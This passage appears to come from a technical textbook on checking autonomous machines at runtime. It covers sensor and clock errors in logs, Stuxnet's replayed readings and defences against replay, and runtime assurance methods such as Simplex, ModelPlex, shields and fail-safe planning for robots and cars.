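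An internal record of a spacecraft's state can be wrong even when no sensor has failed. In Remote Agent's second run, supporting software did not confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so Remote Agent stopped the startup sequence, as its designers intended. Its record then disagreed with the spacecraft's actual state, but Nayak and colleagues report that the discrepancy did no harm.

If the inspection robot's gauge may be wrong by up to half a unit in either direction, then while the robot is away from the dock, a reading of at least 2.5 shows that it obeyed the charge rule at that moment, and a reading below 1.5 shows that it broke the rule. With a reading in between, either is possible. Averaging several readings reduces random error, but it does not correct a gauge that always reads too high.

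Some faults are easy to detect because the readings contradict the model. A gauge stuck at 7 passes the charge rule, but its constant reading reveals the fault because the charge should fall on every drive. A gauge that always reads one unit too high is harder to catch, since every change in its readings is correct. A second gauge that works on a different principle could reveal the error. A second gauge of the same type might not, because the two might drift in the same way as they age.

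Clock errors matter most when a requirement compares events from different devices. Suppose the robot must not enter C until the last person has left. A door sensor logs the person's departure at 10:00:05, and the robot logs its own entry at 10:00:08, so the combined log passes the check. But a clock with an error of 50 parts per million can gain or lose 4.3 seconds a day. Two such clocks may be 8.6 seconds apart a day after being set, so the robot may have entered 5.6 seconds before the person left.

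One remedy is to accept the order of two events only if their recorded times differ by more than the largest possible clock error. Another is to make the robot wait for a message from the door sensor, because a message cannot arrive before it is sent. In 1978, Leslie Lamport developed this idea into a way of ordering events without synchronised clocks. His method can order two events only if a chain of messages or local steps connects them.

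Durations measured on a single clock are more reliable, unless the clock is reset. If a time server sets the robot's clock back three minutes during a 62-minute trip, the log shows 59 minutes and the trip appears to meet a one-hour limit. Programmers avoid this by measuring durations with a counter that only goes up. The counter must keep running when the computer restarts, or the log must at least record the restart.

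### Stuxnet's false readings

Unlike an inaccurate sensor or clock, an attacker can choose false readings that will pass the check. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that attacked industrial controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

Ralph Langner, a security consultant who analysed the code, found that one part of it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before attacking. It then closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges, while replaying the recorded readings in a loop to the plant's control program and the operators' screens. As a result, neither the program nor the operators had reason to react to the rising pressure. A monitor with a correct pressure requirement would also have passed the replayed trace.

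The inspection robot is vulnerable to the same attack. An intruder who controls its main computer could record the gauge readings during a normal trip, then replay them while sending the robot back and forth between B and C. The log would show the robot returning to its dock on time, even though it had run out of charge in the corridor.

Engineers have several defences, each of which relies on something the attacker does not control:

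| Defence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor adds a cryptographic signature to each reading | Changes made after the reading left the sensor | A false reading at the source, or an attacker who has the key |
| The sensor includes a running number in each signed reading | Replay of old readings | The same cases |
| Each log entry includes a fingerprint of the one before | Later changes to a stored log | Entries that were false from the start |
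| The executive adds small random variations to its commands | Readings that do not respond to the variations | An attacker who can see the variations and calculate the response |

The sensor itself has to sign its readings. If the robot's main computer signs them, an intruder who controls that computer can sign false ones. Many industrial sensors send a plain electrical signal and cannot sign anything, so the first device that can sign their readings may be the one under attack.

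The fingerprint in the third row is a cryptographic hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the entry. Since each entry contains the previous entry's hash, altering one entry breaks the chain from that point on. But an attacker who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash. To detect this, engineers must regularly store the latest hash somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

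Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding random variations to the control signal in 2009 as a defence against replayed sensor readings. The robot's executive could slightly change the motor speed at unpredictable moments, and a monitor could check whether the current drawn from the battery changed to match. Readings recorded last week would not contain the matching changes. The variations use some extra energy, and if they are too small, the monitor cannot distinguish the response from ordinary noise.

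Real sensor readings are noisy, so exact repetition can also reveal that an attacker is replaying a recording in a loop. If the last digit of each reading is effectively random and a sensor gives one reading a second, the chance that 21 seconds of readings repeat exactly is one in 10²¹. This check catches only careless attackers, because adding fresh noise to a recording is easy.

Engineers can also compare the log with evidence from outside the robot. If the gauge showed a charge of 3 when the robot arrived at the dock, a full recharge should supply 7 units. If the dock's electricity meter recorded 9, that would suggest that the robot had arrived with 1 and had probably broken the charge rule on the way home. Engineers can make this check only after the robot has returned and recharged.

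## Can checks during operation make up for an unverified planner?

A log can reveal a broken rule only after the machine has broken it. To prevent the violation, something has to test each command before it reaches the motors and overrule the planner if necessary. Runtime assurance is an arrangement that does this. It has four parts:

- an untrusted planner, which proposes commands;
- a trusted monitor, which tests each command in the machine's current state;
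- a trusted fallback, a simple controller that only has to keep the machine safe;
- a switching rule, which determines when the fallback takes control.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which a human pilot filled the planner's role. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9 *g*. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

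As with a plan checker, engineers can change the planner without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the planner itself, and regard runtime assurance as an addition to that confidence.

### When must the fallback take over?

A monitor that switches to the fallback only after a violation switches too late. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall but can no longer stop in time. They therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that meets the requirement now. A safe set *S* is part of the constraint set that the machine never leaves while the fallback is in control.

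The best-known switching rule comes from a design called Simplex. In the form given by *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the monitor predicts the state that the planner's command would lead to. If that state is in *S*, the machine receives the planner's command unchanged. Otherwise it receives the fallback's command.

A machine that starts in *S* then stays there, even if the planner is trying to cause a crash. If the monitor accepts a command, it has checked that the next state is in *S*. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback keeps the machine in *S*.

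Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback is to brake to a standstill. Let *v* be its speed and *b* its deceleration when braking. The reaction time τ runs from the last measurement at which the monitor lets the planner continue until the brakes take effect. The car covers a distance of *v*τ in that time and another *v*²/(2*b*) while braking, so the planner may continue only if the gap *d* satisfies

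*d* ≥ *v*τ + *v*²/(2*b*).

With a reaction time of half a second, the smallest permissible gaps are:

| Speed | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 15 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 50 m | 90 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 105 m | 195 m |

If engineers set the threshold at 45 metres instead of 50 for a car at 20 m/s, the car could hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The formula also assumes that the car does not speed up during the reaction time. If the planner may accelerate at *a*, the condition becomes

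*d* ≥ *v*τ + *a*τ²/2 + (*v* + *a*τ)²/(2*b*).

For the car at 20 m/s with the better brakes, an acceleration of 2 m/s² raises the smallest gap from 50 metres to about 54.

In this example a formula describes the safe set. For machines with more complicated motion, the monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that it reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill, without breaking the requirement on the way.

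### ModelPlex: does the proof still apply?

The braking formula holds only if the car slows at the assumed rate. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a way to check such assumptions during each run. Engineers prove a model safe in advance, and a monitor then checks whether the machine's behaviour still fits that model.

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let *x* be the water level in litres, *m* the maximum and *f* the net flow into the tank in litres per second. The controller chooses a new flow at least once every ε seconds. The model has two parts that repeat in turn:

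- The controller chooses any flow with −1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε.
- The level changes at the rate *f* for at most ε seconds and cannot fall below zero.

This is a hybrid model, because it combines separate decisions with continuous change. Its safety proof is short. If the level is between 0 and *m* when a cycle begins, the flow can add at most *m* − *x* litres before the next decision, so the level is still at most *m* when the cycle ends.

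The real controller may be a large program that does not follow the model, and the real pipes may leak. ModelPlex therefore asks whether the model has any run that leads from one observed state to the next. It gives this question to a theorem prover, which reduces the repeated model to a single cycle and replaces the differential equation with its solution. Some of the resulting conditions are always true. The others depend on the observed values and become the monitor. Writing *x* for the earlier level, *x*⁺ for the later one, *f*⁺ for the flow and *t*⁺ for the time between them, the derived condition is

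−1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε, *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺, *x* ≥ 0, *x*⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε.

For example, if a tank holds 10 litres and its controller sets the inflow every 2 seconds, the highest permitted inflow at a level of 9 litres is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.4, the level two seconds later should be 9.8 litres. A reading of 9.9 would fail the check even though the tank has not overflowed, because the model does not allow that level after an inflow of 0.4.

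Waiting for the next reading would be too late to stop a bad command, so ModelPlex derives three monitors:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks for this tank |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | At the start of each cycle | Whether the model explains the change since the last reading |
| Controller monitor | Before a command reaches the valves | Whether the chosen flow is between −1 and 0.5 |
| Prediction monitor | Before a command reaches the valves | Whether the level could exceed 10 within 2 seconds if the flow is off by up to a stated amount |

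If the flow may be 0.05 higher than commanded, the prediction monitor accepts commands of at most 0.45. It would have accepted 0.4, since the level could then reach only 9.9.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the run began in a permitted starting state and every pair of consecutive observations passes the model monitor, every observed state meets the requirement. They prove that if the prediction monitor also accepts the current command, the machine stays safe until the next decision, including between readings, provided the disturbance stays within its bound. Neither result covers later cycles, which need their own checks.

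When the model monitor fails, the safety proof no longer applies to the run. The machine may still be safe, and it is safe at that moment if the prediction monitor passed in the previous cycle and the disturbance stayed within its bound. The fallback takes over because continued safety is no longer guaranteed. Frequent failures suggest the model needs revising. If no bound on the disturbance is known, the monitor can still detect deviations when readings are taken, but Mitsch and Platzer then promise only a best effort to reduce the danger.

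In a simulation of the tank with a decision every two seconds, the controller monitor rejected an unsafe flow at 4 seconds. An unmodelled inflow of 0.05 began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds. The controller monitor alone would have missed it, because the controller's command was still permitted. In both cases the fallback drained the tank, which never overflowed.

Mitsch and Platzer also derived controller monitors from existing models of road vehicles and a ground robot. They compared a new, fully automatic method with an older one, measuring each monitor by its number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators:

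| Model | Operators, older method | Operators, new method | Time to derive, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 20 | 12 | 0.3 s |
| Cruise control | 84 | 78 | 3.3 s |
| Ground robot | 121 | 108 | 23.4 s |
| Speed limit control | 2,452 | 163 | 2.1 s |

Evaluating a formula with 163 operators takes very little time, so these monitors can run in every control cycle. But the experiment measured only how easily the monitors can be derived, and did not test them on a real car or robot. The new method also could not yet derive prediction monitors.

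Someone also has to turn the derived formula into a program, which can introduce errors. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, later work that produces verified executable code from a verified model. It includes proofs about how the program rounds numbers. A follow-up applied the approach to ground robots that drive between waypoints.

### Shields

A shield blocks actions that would take the system outside a set of safe states computed in advance. It can replace a blocked action or give the planner a list of permitted actions to choose from. Researchers often use shields while a policy is still learning by trial and error, since some errors would damage the machine.

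For a model with finitely many states, a program can find the largest safe set as follows:

1. Start with all states that meet the requirement.
2. Remove every state in which no available action is sure to keep the machine within the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

If the charge rule applies to the inspection robot at every moment, including during drives, 116 of its 132 states obey the rule. A robot at a site with a charge of 2 can only inspect, which breaks the rule, so the first round removes the 8 states where this happens. The second round removes the states where the robot is at a site with a charge of 3, and the third removes those with a charge of 4, because the drive home would take the charge below 2 and another inspection would lead to a state already removed. This leaves 92 states, in which the robot is either at the dock or at a site with a charge of at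 least 5.

The shield makes the shortcut planner safe. When the mission starts with a charge of 9 and the planner selects the drive from B to C, the shield blocks that drive and sends the robot to the dock. The planner's remaining rules then recharge the robot and send it to C, so the robot still completes the mission. A plan checker would have rejected the whole plan and left the robot waiting for another.

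The outcome depends on what counts as an available action. If the robot may stand still indefinitely without using charge, step 2 removes nothing, because a robot parked at B with a charge of 2 obeys the rule forever. The shield would then allow the robot to drive to C, where it would be stranded.

Computing a safe set brings back the problem of state explosion, but for this robot's shield the 22-state abstraction described earlier is enough.

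In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to build shields for learning systems from requirements in temporal logic. Nils Jansen and colleagues later extended the idea to probabilistic models, where a shield blocks actions that are too likely to lead to a violation. In experiments with Pac-Man and simulated service robots, shielded learners needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes. A shield can therefore speed up learning as well as prevent harm, at least when its model of the dangers is accurate, as it was in these simulations.

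### Plans that always end in a safe stop

The safe set for a car in traffic depends on where other road users are, so engineers can't compute a fixed one in advance. Fail-safe planning therefore verifies a new fallback for every plan. In each cycle, the planner proposes a route, and a verifier works out all the places other road users could reach. The verifier accepts the route only if the car can follow its first part and then come to a safe stop without entering any of those places. If the check fails or takes too long, the car carries out the stop from the last accepted plan.

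Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a crossing 25 metres away, where a pedestrian might step out. It plans once a second and can brake at 5 m/s². The first plan is to drive for one second and then stop, which takes 10 metres of driving and 10 metres of braking, so the verifier accepts it. A second later the crossing is 15 metres away. Driving for another second before braking would again take 20 metres, so the verifier rejects that plan unless the pedestrian has walked away. The car then brakes as the first plan specified and stops 5 metres before the crossing.

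In 2020, Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff tested this method on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. In one part of the test, the planner had no information about other road users, but the car still carried out only safe trajectories because the verifier replaced the dangerous ones. This is good evidence that safety under this method does not depend on the planner. However, "safe" here means that the car does not cause an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules, so a driver who runs a red light can still hit it.

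### Model checking in a tenth of a second

The robot in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model checker to find its plans while it drives, so it has no separate planner to supervise. An earlier project had tried this with the model checker Spin in a driving simulation. The check took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and exchanging messages brought the total to about 3 seconds.

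Chandler and colleagues instead built a simple checker into the robot's program. When the laser scanner detects an obstacle ahead, the program labels a small, 15-state model of where the robot could be after turning or driving on. It then checks the claim that no path stays safe until it reaches a state with a clear way ahead. A counterexample is a safe path to such a state, so the robot uses it as a plan of up to four steps.

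They compared this with a simple controller that reacts to one obstacle at a time. Each method made 45 runs out of a cul-de-sac and two five-minute runs in an enclosed area that contained a cul-de-sac and a free-standing object:

| | Simple controller | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 45 cul-de-sac runs | 3 | 0 |
| Collisions in two five-minute runs | 6 | 0 |
| Time spent back at the cul-de-sac in the two runs | 89 s and 79 s | 0 s and 12 s |

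Planning took between 2.5 and 21.62 milliseconds, well within the 100-millisecond deadline. Lafratta, Porr and colleagues (2024) had used the same limit in *Closed-loop Multi-step Planning* because the motors of their earlier robot received new commands ten times a second. The checker needed at most 372 bytes of memory.

The timings are convincing for this robot, but the evidence on collisions is weaker. All three crashes in the cul-de-sac happened with the simple controller, but there would be about a one in eight chance of that even if both methods were equally likely to crash there. By the zero-failure bound, 45 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 6.4%. The method also assumes that nothing else moves and that sensor errors stay within a known bound. It avoids obstacles but doesn't steer towards a goal. The robot once needed three plans in a row to escape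 the cul-de-sac, and Chandler and colleagues concede that it might get trapped in some situations.

### Standards and flights

The standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance, in 2017. It first covered drones, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft more generally. It describes how to surround a complex function, such as a learned controller, with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers can then focus the most demanding verification on these simpler parts, but they still have to convince the aviation authority that the whole aircraft is safe.

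In 2022 and 2023, the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA flew learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16, including in mock dogfights against a human pilot. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Human pilots on board could switch the learned controller off, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The programme shows how quickly engineers can change an untrusted controller when a trusted fallback is available, but its fallback was a trained pilot on board, which a small drone does not have.

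### What the guarantee depends on

A runtime monitor relies on sensor readings, which can be wrong. If the car's sensors may overestimate the gap by up to 2 metres and underestimate the speed by up to 0.5 m/s, the smallest safe gap reading at 20 m/s rises from 50 metres to about 54. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to machines whose sensors reveal only part of their state. A larger margin can therefore compensate for sensor errors of known size, but no margin helps if the sensors miss the obstacle altogether.

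Disturbance bounds have a similar weakness. On ice, the car might brake at only 1 m/s². If the monitor assumes 5 m/s² and switches at 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at almost 18 m/s. A model monitor would detect that the car was slowing too little, but only after braking had begun. Engineers can assume the worst road surface, measure grip as the car drives, or lower its speed in freezing weather. These measures make the assumption more plausible but don't prove it.

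The planner and the monitor may also fail together. Suppose a planner issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a million hours. But if 1% of the dangerous commands result from a camera fault that also causes the monitor to miss them, one gets through about every 91,000 hours. Separate sensors and computers reduce this risk. In Chandler and colleagues' robot, planning and checking use the same laser scan, so both miss any obstacle that the scan misses.

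Engineers can look for such failures by creating faults on purpose. Farrell and colleagues report that monitors in the project on removing space debris detected faults that the engineers had injected. These results cover only the faults that the engineers thought to inject.

The fallback can be dangerous too. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, but here staying put would have been much safer.

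Some machines cannot simply stop. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS and the drone may lose its radio signal. Its fallback is to retrace its path and land, but it could hit a wall or a person on the way, so the engineers also had to analyse the hazards of the return flight. Whatever the fallback, the switching argument requires proof that it keeps the machine within the safe set, even if the fault that triggered it is still present.

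### Safe machines that do not finish the job

Cautious assumptions lead to needless interventions. If the monitor always assumes braking at 2.5 m/s², it intervenes when a car travelling at 20 m/s is 90 metres from an obstacle. On a dry road where the car can brake at 5 m/s², that is up to 40 metres too early. Unexpected braking may also cause a collision from behind, and people may switch off a system that intervenes too often. Better measurements allow smaller margins, and a gentler fallback makes each intervention less disruptive. Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment to avoid disturbing pilots who are flying low on purpose, which leaves less room for errors in its data.

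A monitor that enforces only safety may also prevent a mission from ever finishing. Suppose new carpet makes each move use 4 units of charge, and engineers update the inspection robot's shield to match. The robot can leave the dock with 10 units and reach B with 6, which is just enough to get home with 2. An inspection would leave it with 5, so the shield blocks the inspection. A planner that keeps retrying the inspection would send the robot to B and back forever, obeying the charge rule on every trip without inspecting anything.

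*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that most safety filters for cars have this limitation because they check only for immediate dangers such as collisions. It proposes also testing whether a command leaves the mission achievable, for example whether the car can still reach its checkpoints within the remaining budget. For the robot, such a test would reject the first trip to B and let the executive report that the battery is too small for the mission. But, like a plan checker, the test cannot ensure that the planner finds a plan when the mission is possible.
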